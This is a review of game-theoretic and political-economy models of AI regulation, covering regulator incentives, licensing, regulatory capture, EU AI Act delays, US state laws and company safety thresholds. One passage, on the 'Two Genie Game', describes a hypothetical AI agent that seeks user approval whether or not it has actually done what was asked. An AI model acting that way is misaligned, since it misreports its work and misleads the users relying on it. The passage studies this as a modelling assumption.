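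Alalawi and colleagues also try a cost of 5 for careful regulation, which is more than the 4 a regulator can earn from adoption. Careful regulation then loses money even if every user is discerning, unless the reward for catching developers is high. And where unsafe AI is still useful to users, their caution leaves them worse off because they turn it down. The high-cost case is plausible because evaluations of frontier models need scarce experts and a lot of computing power, and Alalawi and colleagues recommend public investment in testing.

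The model also leaves out users who trust every regulator. When all regulators are careful, these users do as well as discerning ones, and better if checking a reputation takes any effort. Discerning users could then become rare and careless regulators could return, as they do under vigilant pay when developers stop looking at the regulator.

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) examines how users come to favour a safer product. Two AI agents compete for users. One tries to leave users satisfied, whether or not it has really done what they asked. The other puts every request through a fixed audit of possible harms and sometimes refuses or changes it, so it is often less useful to the person asking. Users hear about each other's experiences and switch to the agent that seems better.

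Under certain assumptions about how readily users notice such reports, there is a tipping share of users below which the community tends to drift back to the approval-seeking agent and above which the audited agent usually takes over. With a tipping share of 40%, the odds favour the audited agent only if the community has more than 10 members who judge independently. The community's size also has an upper limit, because a large community may use up its resources before it has switched.

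An audit can be widely adopted and still measure the wrong things. Lewis-Sandy imagines one that weighs honesty heavily and neglects greed. If the audited agent is much more useful to individuals than its rival, everyone may come to choose it even though it leaves the community worse off, and users then have no rival to compare it with. The same could happen to the discerning users in Alalawi and colleagues' model if a regulator earned its good reputation by testing for the wrong danger.

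### Licences that make violators stay away

Private regulators also have to please the developers who hire them. Bova and colleagues expect developers to pay more to regulators that judge them favourably. *Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons in AI Regulation via Dynamic Licensing*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, warns of a race to the bottom and proposes licences that depend on the outcomes people experience. The aim is a separating equilibrium, in which compliant and non-compliant AI models are treated differently because the choice with the highest payoff differs between them.

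Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out a mechanism of this general kind. A developer pays an entry fee *C* and picks a licence, which determines how much it may earn given the evidence from a test. The licences must satisfy two conditions:

expected earnings ≤ *C* under every licence, for a developer that violates the requirement

expected earnings > *C* under at least one licence, for a developer that meets it

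Suppose the requirement is a failure rate below 10%. Entry costs 9, and the licence lets a developer earn 10 if its AI model passes one randomly chosen test case and nothing if it fails. A developer whose model fails 5% of the time expects to earn 9.5 and enters, while one whose model fails 20% of the time expects to earn 8 and stays out. The regulator doesn't need to know each developer's failure rate, provided that each developer knows its own and cares about its average profit.

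For some requirements, no such scheme works. Suppose a model must fail less than 10% of the time on each of two tasks. One model fails 18% of the time on the first task and never on the second, and another does the reverse. Neither model complies, but a developer that switches between them at random with equal probability fails 9% of the time on each task and meets the requirement. Its expected earnings are the average of what the two models would earn. Licences that keep out both models therefore also keep out the mixture and any honest developer whose results look the same.

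Singh and colleagues prove that the conditions can hold only if every mixture of non-compliant results is itself non-compliant and the set of non-compliant results includes its boundary. A checklist of separate requirements often breaks the mixture rule, and the regulator then has to let in some violators or turn away some compliant developers.

Outcome-based licences reduce the need for a regulator to be good at catching rule-breakers. They still depend on someone choosing the test cases fairly and recording the results, and the regulator in this mechanism has no costs that might tempt it to do otherwise.

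### Imitation and the single national agency

The assumption that regulators copy better-paid peers and occasionally try something new fits private auditors, who can see which of their competitors prosper. It fits a national agency less well, because the agency makes no profit and may have no peer in its own country. The population in the model could instead represent agencies in different countries, or policies that a single agency tries over the years, keeping the ones that protect its budget. The payoffs would also need to change. An agency with a fixed budget gets its money whether or not people adopt AI, so discerning users could no longer make careless regulation unprofitable.

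Bova and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with developers, since large AI companies may plan ahead more than they imitate. Their main result would still hold, because a regulator that reasons by backward induction also chooses low quality under a bounty and high quality under vigilant pay. In the basic model of Alalawi and colleagues, careful regulation disappears even without imitation, because carelessness gives a regulator a higher payoff whatever the others do. The cycles and the occasional lapses under vigilant pay are less certain because they depend on how players learn.

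The number of regulators matters as well. If one strategy always pays *d* more than another, the chance that a single regulator trying the better strategy converts all the others is

e^(β*d*(*N* − 1))

times the chance of the reverse. *N* is the number of regulators, and β measures how strongly they respond to differences in pay. Under vigilant pay *d* is 0.2. With 50 regulators and a β of 1, the better strategy is about 18,000 times as likely to take over. With five regulators it is only 2.2 times as likely, so luck plays a large part.

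Bova and colleagues list a β of 0.02, which suits developers, whose payoffs differ by tens. If regulators responded just as weakly to a payoff difference of 0.2, the ratio would be only 1.2 even with 50 regulators. Bova and colleagues' results held when they varied β moderately, but a market with few regulators would probably need a payment well above the minimum.

Alalawi and colleagues study their model in infinite populations and in populations of 100. In the basic version, careful regulation dies out in both cases. One of their claims about infinite populations contradicts their equations. They list a state with trusting users, safe developers and careless regulators as stable when rewards are available and unsafe AI is harmful. But a developer in that state gains 0.5 by switching to unsafe development, so the state would not be stable.

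In all these models, the regulators change their conduct but keep the same aim, which is income minus costs. The government that pays them has no payoff. Under vigilant pay, it has to keep paying 1.2 to every regulator even after unsafe work has disappeared. A government that cared about its budget would be tempted to stop, and regulators that expected the payments to stop would not invest in quality to begin with.

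## Developers whose growth changes the regulator's aims

Paying regulators to be vigilant fails when the government stops funding it. A large industry can also reward regulators with future jobs, or the politicians above them with campaign money or votes, and it may want lenient rules in return. If the industry's size affects the regulator's aims, those aims are endogenous, and developers affect future requirements simply by growing.

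### Regulation as something an industry buys

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. In his account, an industry wants the state's power to coerce more than it wants cash, because new companies would enter the industry to share the cash. American oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year or more. Stigler put the equivalent in cash at $2.5 billion, but refiners would have had to split that with every newcomer. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to use it to keep out rivals.

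The industry gives politicians votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, in return for favorable rules. Voters rarely resist because each rule costs them little, so they have no reason to find out about it. But a politician who turns down ten large industries can expect all ten to support a more obliging successor.

Stigler tested this on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (trucks competed mostly on short trips), and where more of the roads had good surfaces. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed 14,000 pounds on trucks serving one railway station, but only 7,000 on trucks serving two or more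 stations, because those trucks competed with the trains.

However, a public-interest regulator would also care about the quality of the roads, since heavy trucks damage weak ones. A second test, on which occupations obtained licensing laws early, gave weak results. A critic writing in ProMarket says that Stigler "overclaims" but credits him with major contributions. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman defends Stigler's broader insights in a less absolute form.

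Stigler thought larger industries pay more for legislation, because their programmes cost society more and provoke more opposition, but that what they pay grows more slowly than their size. The smallest industries therefore cannot afford to seek legislation. On this reasoning, a young AI industry might have little influence at first and then gain it quickly as it grows.

### Paying an agency to keep quiet

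Stigler explains why politicians might favour an industry, but an agency can favour one even when the politicians above it are honest. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, published in a journal in 1991) models a firm, an agency and a Congress that seeks to maximise social welfare. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive. The agency sometimes finds out and can prove it, but can also claim to have found nothing. Congress has no other source of information. If the agency reports nothing, Congress has to leave a firm with cheap technology some extra profit, so that firm would like to buy the agency's silence.

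Let *R* be what silence is worth to the firm. Passing a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + *c*), because bribes are risky and favours are worth less to officials than cash. Congress can prevent a deal by paying the agency a bonus *B* for reporting a cheap technology, as long as

(1 + *c*)*B* ≥ *R*

The firm then never pays a bribe, but Congress still has to raise the bonus through taxes, so it also tries to reduce *R*. When the agency reports nothing, Congress lets the firm keep less of what it saves, which gives the firm less reason to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole expect that collusion affects regulation more through the rules designed to prevent it than through visible cases.

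The earlier example of a lone developer shows how this could work for a safety requirement. Suppose the developer's research has already lowered its cost parameter *k* from 2 to 1, and only the agency has noticed. If the agency doesn't report this, the requirement stays at 0.5 and compliance costs the developer 0.125. If it does, the requirement rises to 1 and compliance costs 0.5. The agency's silence therefore saves the developer 0.375, and with *c* at 0.25 the bonus has to be at least 0.3.

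The legislature could instead promise to raise the requirement only to 0.75. Silence is then worth 0.156, and the bonus falls to 0.125. Society loses about 0.03 because the requirement is too low. But if each dollar of tax does 30 cents of economic damage (roughly the American figure that Laffont and Tirole mention), the smaller bonus saves about 0.05, so even an honest legislature would choose the weaker requirement.

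Growth makes the problem worse. If the developer's compliance costs grow tenfold, so does *R*, and the bonus must grow tenfold too. Few governments would pay civil servants on that basis, while a growing company can easily offer them better jobs. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a firm may prefer promising future jobs to paying bribes, because hiring former regulators shows current ones that it rewards leniency. They find that allowing such jobs only after certain reports usually works better than banning them.

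### Callander's race

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that a government cannot write the right rule for AI into law before the companies become powerful, because nobody knows the right rule yet. In an established industry, a government that knew the right rule could do this. Like Gans, he assumes that regulators learn about harm mostly from the use of AI. But use also makes the industry larger, which gives it more political power. By the time the regulator learns the right rule, the industry may therefore be too powerful for the regulator to impose it.

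Whether a planner can withdraw AI is an assumption in Gans's model, whereas Callander argues that the ability to withdraw it declines as the industry grows.

A large market does not automatically bring political power. According to Callander, an interest group's power depends on how many voters it and its supply chain include, how sympathetic its message is, how much money it has, and whether its supporters live where the electoral system makes their votes count. The cryptocurrency industry employs relatively few people, but it used the wealth of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

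Callander also expects politics to affect the technology. The first companies in the market gain influence first and can lobby for standards that suit their own methods. A newcomer with a different method risks facing rules that work against it, so it copies the leaders. The industry may then settle on whatever approach came first, even if another would have been better or safer.

### The race in numbers

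Callander's chapter presents an argument but does not solve a model. It has no equation for how quickly evidence arrives or influence grows, so it cannot show whether a regulator should act now or wait. The following illustration compares the two options numerically.

A requirement of strictness *x* prevents harm worth *bx* and costs society *x*²/2. The value of *b* is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. Industry influence *w* makes the regulator discount the harm, so that it maximises

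(1 − *w*)*bx* − *x*²/2

and chooses *x* = (1 − *w*)*b*. The public's welfare is still *bx* − *x*²/2. If the regulator acts now, there is no influence yet, but it has to use the average *b* of 1. If it waits, it learns *b*, but by then *w* may have grown.

| | Requirement if *b* is 0.5 | Requirement if *b* is 1.5 | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wait, *w* stays 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.625 |
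| Wait, *w* reaches 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.525 |
| Wait, *w* reaches 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.469 |

Expected welfare after waiting is 0.625(1 − *w*²), which equals 0.5 when *w* is about 0.45. Below that level the regulator should wait, because the benefit of what it learns exceeds the harm from the developer's influence. If *w* rises by 0.1 a year, waiting is better only if the evidence arrives within about four and a half years.

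Here *w* can stand for a change in the regulator's aims or a loss of power. A regulator that has come to care less about harm would choose these requirements, and so would a public-spirited one that has to give way to the industry to the same extent. Callander mostly has a loss of power in mind.

The illustration leaves out harm that occurs during the wait, which would favour acting sooner. It also assumes that the regulator can commit to keeping an early requirement. If the industry could reopen it later, the final requirement would be (1 − *w*)*b* whether the regulator acted early or waited, and acting early would gain nothing.

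Slowing the industry down may not help the regulator learn *b* before the industry gains too much influence. Suppose that halving the rate of adoption doubles the time it takes to learn *b*, but also halves the yearly growth of *w*. When the evidence arrives, the industry has as much influence as it would have had at the original rate. A slower rollout helps if evidence also comes from laboratories or with time, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Otherwise the regulator has to reduce how much influence the industry gains per unit of evidence.

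### Two ways to weaken the link

Callander proposes two remedies aimed at that link between adoption and influence. One is to shield regulation from politics by giving it to an independent agency. In the United States, changing such an agency's powers may require more than a simple majority in the Senate, so they are harder for an industry to undo. The legislature could create a new agency for AI or assign AI to an existing one in advance. If it does neither, companies and activists can look for whichever agency suits them best. Callander acknowledges that the industry might capture the agency instead, and the bonus in Laffont and Tirole's model shows why independence alone would not prevent that.

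The other remedy is to let AI companies grow but keep the sources of political power apart. For example, the government could keep the companies with the most money separate from those with many employees and a popular message. Callander suggests considering this separation when deciding whether to regulate the general AI model or the applications built on it. Laufer and colleagues analysed the same decision only in terms of incentives to invest in safety, and the two considerations could favour different choices.

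Callander hopes that a divided industry would also be more informative, because rival companies would reveal what they know when they lobby. However, his earlier work with Li found that competition makes it harder to get reliable information from companies. He mentions that result in his chapter but doesn't reconcile it with this hope. Lobbying might reveal more if companies could disprove each other's claims, but not if they all profited from hiding the same danger.

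### Overreach

Influence can also make requirements too strict. If *w* is −0.5, perhaps because of public alarm or an agency's wish to expand, the regulator treats harm as one and a half times as large as it is. It sets requirements of 0.75 and 2.25, and expected welfare is again 0.469. Overreach and capture of the same size reduce welfare equally here because the cost of strictness is quadratic. With other cost functions, one could be worse.

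The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, fears that strict AI rules would themselves result from regulatory capture. It uses a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle named after bootleggers and Baptists. Both groups supported bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because a ban removed their legal competition. In the AI version, sincere safety advocates supply the moral case, and established developers support rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. R Street also argues that competition, with falling prices and frequent changes in which company leads, gives established developers a reason to seek protection. Lobbying for stricter rules is another way to raise rivals' costs, and it doesn't require the useful research that a company had to do in Puller's model.

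Laffont and Tirole find a similar alliance between groups with opposite aims. They add environmentalists who want the firm to produce less because it pollutes. When Congress lacks information, it orders less output from a high-cost firm, so the environmentalists would also pay the agency to withhold what it knows. To reduce what they gain from this, Congress changes its rules so that a low-cost firm keeps more profit. The firm therefore gains when its opponents become better organised. This result depends on Congress being unable to shut the firm down. If it could, better-organised environmentalists might well hurt the firm.

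R Street proposes private governance, in which standard-setters and insurers compete to provide trustworthy assurance. It argues that public officials respond to pressure from the companies they regulate, while private regulators respond mainly to their reputation with users. But in the model of Bova and colleagues, private regulators invested in quality only under certain government payment schemes.

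Ball (2025) keeps a larger role for government in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could opt into oversight by competing private bodies that the government authorises and supervises, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball objects to a central regulator on both political and practical grounds, and notes that people with very different views doubt whether anyone should have absolute control over AI. His scheme limits the damage that one captured or overzealous body can do, but the agency that authorises them all remains an obvious target for lobbying.

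### A neutral regulator that looks captured

Large companies often do well under regulation, and Stigler's followers take this as evidence of capture. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows that the same pattern can arise when no company has any influence. Its main example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines.

In Carpenter's model, a drug regulator wants to protect its reputation for safety. It watches trial results and updates its estimate of how dangerous a drug is. Approving a harmful drug would permanently damage its reputation, so it waits until the expected benefit exceeds the estimated danger by a margin, which is larger when the regulator is less certain. Patients press for approval while it waits.

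One result is that familiar companies get faster decisions. The regulator's remaining uncertainty after a review of length *t* is

1/(1/*v* + *t*/σ²)

where *v* is its uncertainty at the start and σ² measures how noisy the trials are. Suppose that σ² is 1, and that *v* is 2 for an unknown company but close to 1 for a company whose many earlier products the regulator has examined. If the regulator wanted to reduce its uncertainty to 0.25 in both cases, it would need 3.5 years of review for the unknown company and 3 for the familiar one. (Carpenter's actual rule also depends on the estimated danger.) Familiarity can even outweigh a somewhat worse than average safety record.

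The first drug for a disease also has an advantage over later ones, because Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a treatment stop pressing for new ones. If 1,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 60% of them, approving it satisfies 600 people. A second drug that cures 80% would satisfy only 320 of the remaining 400. The regulator therefore has less reason to hurry the second drug's approval, even though that drug is better. The second drug can have the advantage if the improvement is very large, for instance from a 10% cure rate to 90%.

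An agency can approve products from large, early companies quickly and make newcomers wait without being controlled by the industry, though an outsider might conclude that it is. An AI regulator that reviewed models before release could do the same, because it would know the largest developers best and the public might be less impatient for the fifth good chatbot than for the first.

Carpenter's model is a stopping problem rather than a game, because companies submit products at a fixed rate whatever the regulator does. He argues that a solvable game would have to leave out the clinical evidence, the patients and the order of entry. He also proposes ways to distinguish his explanation from regulatory capture. If he is right, the advantage of large companies should shrink once researchers account for how many products each has submitted before. The advantage of early products should depend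 on how well patients are organised, whereas under capture theory it would depend on how well producers are organised.

Peltzman makes the related point that a safety rule can help large companies and still benefit the public. Complying with the FDA's testing requirements and the American banking reforms of 2010 was expensive, and large companies could afford it more easily than small ones.

### Should a model explain the regulator's motives?

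The main argument for treating the regulator's motives as endogenous is that models with a fixed public-interest regulator can lead to dangerous advice. The two-stage rule of Guerreiro and colleagues and Puller's findings in favour of discretion both assume a regulator that uses its power for the public. In the race illustration, the freedom to wait and adjust makes the public better off by 0.125 when *w* is zero, but worse off by 0.031 when *w* reaches 0.5.

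A model with only benevolent regulators also gives no reason to limit their powers. Laffont and Tirole note that restricting a benevolent Congress's options can only reduce welfare in their model, but limits on authority may help when nobody in government is benevolent. In a companion paper, *Regulatory Institutions*, they examine whether mistrust of regulators explains why governments give them narrow mandates. Working out how much power an AI agency should have therefore requires a model in which the agency might misuse that power.

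One counterargument is that the loss from capture can be measured only against a public-interest benchmark. An influence of 0.5 produces a loss of 0.156, the difference between the 0.625 that a neutral regulator would achieve and the 0.469 achieved under that influence. Laffont and Tirole first solve their model without collusion to provide such a benchmark.

Extra parameters also make a model harder to refute. An observed requirement of 0.75, for example, could come from a captured regulator facing a large harm (*b* = 1.5, *w* = 0.5), a neutral one facing a moderate harm (*b* = 0.75, *w* = 0), or an overzealous one facing a small harm (*b* = 0.5, *w* = −0.5). Wallach, reviewing a book on capture that Carpenter edited with the historian David Moss, reports their complaint that most claims of capture lack rigorous evidence.

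Laws limit what agencies can do, whatever their officials want. Suppose a statute keeps the requirement between 0.5 and 1.5, the right levels for the smallest and largest possible harm. With *w* at −0.5, these limits raise expected welfare from 0.469 to 0.609. With *w* at 0.5, they raise it only to 0.484, because capture lowers welfare most when the harm is large, and a low floor doesn't help then. Such limits would protect the public better against overreach than against capture. The industry can also lobby the legislature to weaken or remove them.

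The arguments against endogenous motives are good reasons to constrain *w*, but not to set it to zero. A modeller can first solve the problem for a neutral regulator and then find how much influence would reverse the advice. In the race, the advice reverses when *w* reaches about 0.45 in either direction. A recommendation that reversed at 0.05 would be safe only for an agency exceptionally well protected from pressure, while one that held up to 0.8 would suit almost any agency. To estimate *w*, researchers need evidence other than the requirement, such as records of who lobbied, what officials knew when they decided and where they worked afterwards.

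## Whether requirements have been kept, and whom the changes served

Governments and AI companies changed several requirements in 2025 and 2026, which allows a rough test of the models' assumptions. A committed regulator would have kept its rules. A revising one would have adjusted them as compliance became cheaper or more expensive, and a learning one would have changed them when evidence about the danger changed. An influenced regulator would have conceded more to the industry than a neutral one would have. Influence is the hardest to establish because outsiders can see the new rule but have to infer its aim.

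### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses like recruitment and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to tie these dates to the availability of technical standards or other help with compliance. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Parliament and the national governments rejected that mechanism in favour of fixed dates. In comments published by the Council of the European Union (2026), Ireland had argued for fixed extensions because they would give everyone legal certainty. The new law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.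 Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products, delays of sixteen and twelve months.

| Kind of regulator | What it would have done | Does this fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Started the high-risk duties on the original dates | No, though other parts of the Act started on time |
| Revising | Delayed the duties if compliance cost more than expected | Yes |
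| Learning | Changed the rules after new evidence of danger | Yes for two new bans, no for the delay |
| Influenced | Eased the duties that cost companies most | Yes, but a neutral regulator might have done the same |

The EU kept its dates for companies that build general-purpose models. Their duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The delay mainly helps companies that use AI for high-risk purposes. In the supply chain model of Laufer and colleagues, a developer that had already met its own floor lost money when the regulator dropped the specialist's floor. The comparison is loose because the EU's duties for general-purpose models mostly concern documentation and copyright, but it is a reason to doubt that the delay benefited frontier developers.

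The official reason for the delay is consistent with a regulator that revises its requirements. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to late standards and late preparation by national authorities. In the models of Yao and Puller, compliance is expensive when companies have done too little research, whereas much of the extra cost here came from delays on the public side.

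An employee of an EU think tank, interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing the bodies that write AI standards. Under the Commission's plan, that tactic could have postponed the duties, at least up to any final deadline. Under a fixed date, a company that slows the standards makes its own compliance harder, so it has less reason to do so unless it expects lawmakers to delay the duties again.

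An invented example shows how much that expectation matters. Suppose preparing now costs a company 4. If it waits and the date holds, it has to rush and pays 10. If the date is postponed, it can prepare later using published standards and pays only 2. If the probability of postponement is *p*, waiting costs 10 − 8*p* on average, so the company waits if *p* is above 75%. Companies that had waited benefited from the 2026 delay, which probably raised *p* for the next deadline. If most companies wait again, enforcing the duties in December 2027 will be more disruptive, which makes another delay more likely. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on a further extension, but the original dates were also fixed before they were postponed.

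The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. (A separate rule covers systems for public authorities.) A company therefore has a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the product safer.

### New bans in the same law

The law that delayed the high-risk duties also made some rules stricter. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) reports that two new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. In the law's preamble, lawmakers cite the spread of "nudification" apps since the original Act. One would expect such changes from a regulator that learns from how AI systems are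 used.

A general-purpose image generator can fall under the bans even if nobody designed it for this purpose. Its developer breaks the rule if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate. Under the preamble, adequacy depends partly on the state of the art, so the requirement can become stricter without a new law. In Puller's terms, a developer that invents a better filter may have to install it everywhere, but its rivals may have to do the same.

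Few companies would openly defend nudification apps, so even a regulator influenced by industry could have banned them. Belgium made the ban a condition of its support for the law. In statements attached to the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it also regretted that providers of systems already on the market were allowed until 2 December 2026 to comply with the requirement to mark AI-generated content, four months longer than providers of new systems. Belgium warned of the danger from deepfakes in the meantime.

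### Who gained from the delay

The Commission estimated its proposal could save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs. It received 513 responses to its main call for evidence and held many private meetings with interested parties. It did no formal impact assessment because it regarded the changes as technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing, though Parliament and the national governments soon found an alternative to its plan for the start dates.

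*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call for simplification. Raposo, by contrast, thinks that the Act over-regulates. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels mostly gave itself more time.

National governments gained time too. Germany had suggested extending the governments' own deadline for setting up supervisory bodies, and Ireland wanted the other governments to consider it. A government that is behind schedule has a reason to postpone a rule even if no company asks it to. Models that attribute every departure from the public interest to industry influence would omit this motive.

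Parliament and the national governments gave the Commission until August 2027 to decide where existing product laws make parts of the AI Act unnecessary. The Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about this deadline, because it wanted to make such decisions whenever new overlaps appeared. A model that treats "the EU" as one regulator with one level of commitment is therefore misleading, because the lawmakers limited the discretion of the body that applies their law.

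### American states and the federal government

In the United States, one government may keep a requirement that another is trying to remove. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the best-known early attempt at a state law for frontier AI. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

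In the same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it runs for longer before responding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. A regulator committed to the bill's threshold would have had to keep using a poor measure of danger.

A learning regulator could update the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that an agency could do this well, and they warn that companies might keep their models just below the threshold. They would instead apply the rules to any company that spends more than a certain amount per year on AI research or computing power. They think the main task of regulation for now may be to help the public and the government understand the risks.

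California and New York have since passed laws on catastrophic risk, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that both cover risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The damage figure is twice the one in SB 1047. Lawmakers may have learned something from the earlier debate, compromised to avoid another veto, or given in to lobbying, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

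The federal government has moved in the other direction. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) report in *Generative Influence*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, that an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI failed in 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order with the same aim. Industry influence could explain these efforts, but so could a sincere fear of losing a technology race or a desire for a single set of national rules.

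Whatever the motive, developers have to estimate whether a state's law will survive. Suppose the developer in the first section's invented case has to choose its safety spending before it knows whether the full test will apply. High spending is more profitable only if the test has more than a 25% chance of surviving. A state fully committed to its test could therefore fail to influence developers that expect the federal government to override it. The developer also has a reason to lobby for the override, since its profit would rise from 6 to 10 if the override were certain.

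### When the developer writes the requirement

Some requirements are not backed by law, such as those in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The leading AI companies have also published safety policies, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Laws such as SB 53 increasingly require companies to have such a policy, but the companies have largely chosen their own thresholds.

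Under these policies, the developer is its own regulator. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, including its commitment to pause development. Anterola and colleagues describe the change to the section on cyberattacks. In the earlier version, Anthropic said that AI abilities in this area might pose serious risks but that the right threshold was still unclear. The new version dropped the category, although Anthropic still tests for these abilities. A committed company would have kept the category, and one that had learned enough about the danger would have set a threshold. Anthropic did neither, so the change looks more like a revision.

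Fudenberg and Koh's race model helps explain why a company might weaken a promise to pause. At intermediate risk, slowing down benefits a company only if its rival does too, so a promise to pause unilaterally isn't credible. In their numerical example, however, a leader that slowed down until its rival caught up would lose only about 1.5% of its expected profit, which a company might accept if it cared even slightly about harm to others.

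Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem". Google DeepMind states in its policy that its measures will protect society only if other companies provide similar protection, and OpenAI takes other companies' behaviour into account when it assesses its own risks. A promise that depends on what rivals do is easier to believe than an unconditional one. But it can become an excuse if every company points to the others, especially when outsiders cannot check whether anyone has crossed a threshold.

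### Thresholds that outsiders can compare

Outsiders would currently struggle even to compare the thresholds. Anterola and colleagues cite a review of twelve company policies by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine policies included thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical, depend on what a model can do. For instance, a model reaches High if it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model would add enough expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

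Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies, which each could exceed. For cyberattacks, they would measure the harm that an AI model is likely to add. For each type of attack,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one type of attack, 2% succeed, and each success causes $10 million in damage. The expected harm is $200 million. If a new AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $450 million, so the model adds $250 million. Restricting access to trusted customers might reduce the added harm to a fifth of that, or $50 million. If the limit on added harm were $100 million, the developer could offer the model to those customers but not to the public.

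The calculation is simple, but its inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for yearly global cybercrime damage, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. They treat their other cyber figures as illustrations, and they find too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons. A company that wanted a weak threshold could therefore defend one by choosing convenient estimates. Under a common method, it would at least have to show which estimates it had chosen.

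### Studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. Their definition therefore excludes lobbying that fails and lobbying that leads to a policy that is good for everyone. Three studies have looked for capture in AI policy, and they provide more evidence of attempted influence than of influence that worked or harmed the public.

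Tanglis and O'Grady searched federal lobbying records for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found 1,332 lobbyists working on these issues in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Many lobbyists have several clients, so the number of lobbyist-client pairs was higher. It rose from 1,672 to 6,110, and companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 2025 pairs.

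These numbers show that many more people are trying to influence AI policy, and that most of them represent companies. They don't show how much time each lobbyist spent on AI or what the client wanted. Much of the growth came from industries such as health care and finance, which buy AI and may want strict requirements for the developers that sell it. Tanglis and O'Grady say that the surge "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but Congress also passed no major AI law from 2020 to 2022, when lobbying was flat.

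Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 about how companies exert influence. They spoke to experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine. Most of them did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules than about the strict rules in Stigler's account, which protect large companies.

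Interviews can reveal private dealings that public records omit. Several experts described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act, for instance through a broad exemption for open-source models. But such a small sample can't show how common a tactic is or whether it changed a law. The experts also named 14 public-interest goals for AI regulation, so they might not have agreed on which policies counted as harmful.

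Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery and exaggerated claims about technology, and searched for them in 100 news articles. They had collected 25 of the articles themselves and sampled the other 75 from Reuters, mostly from around the international AI summits. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms.

The total depends heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected, but in only 3% of those from Reuters. For officials who moved between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. The mechanisms were also hard to identify consistently. Two people read each article. They at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

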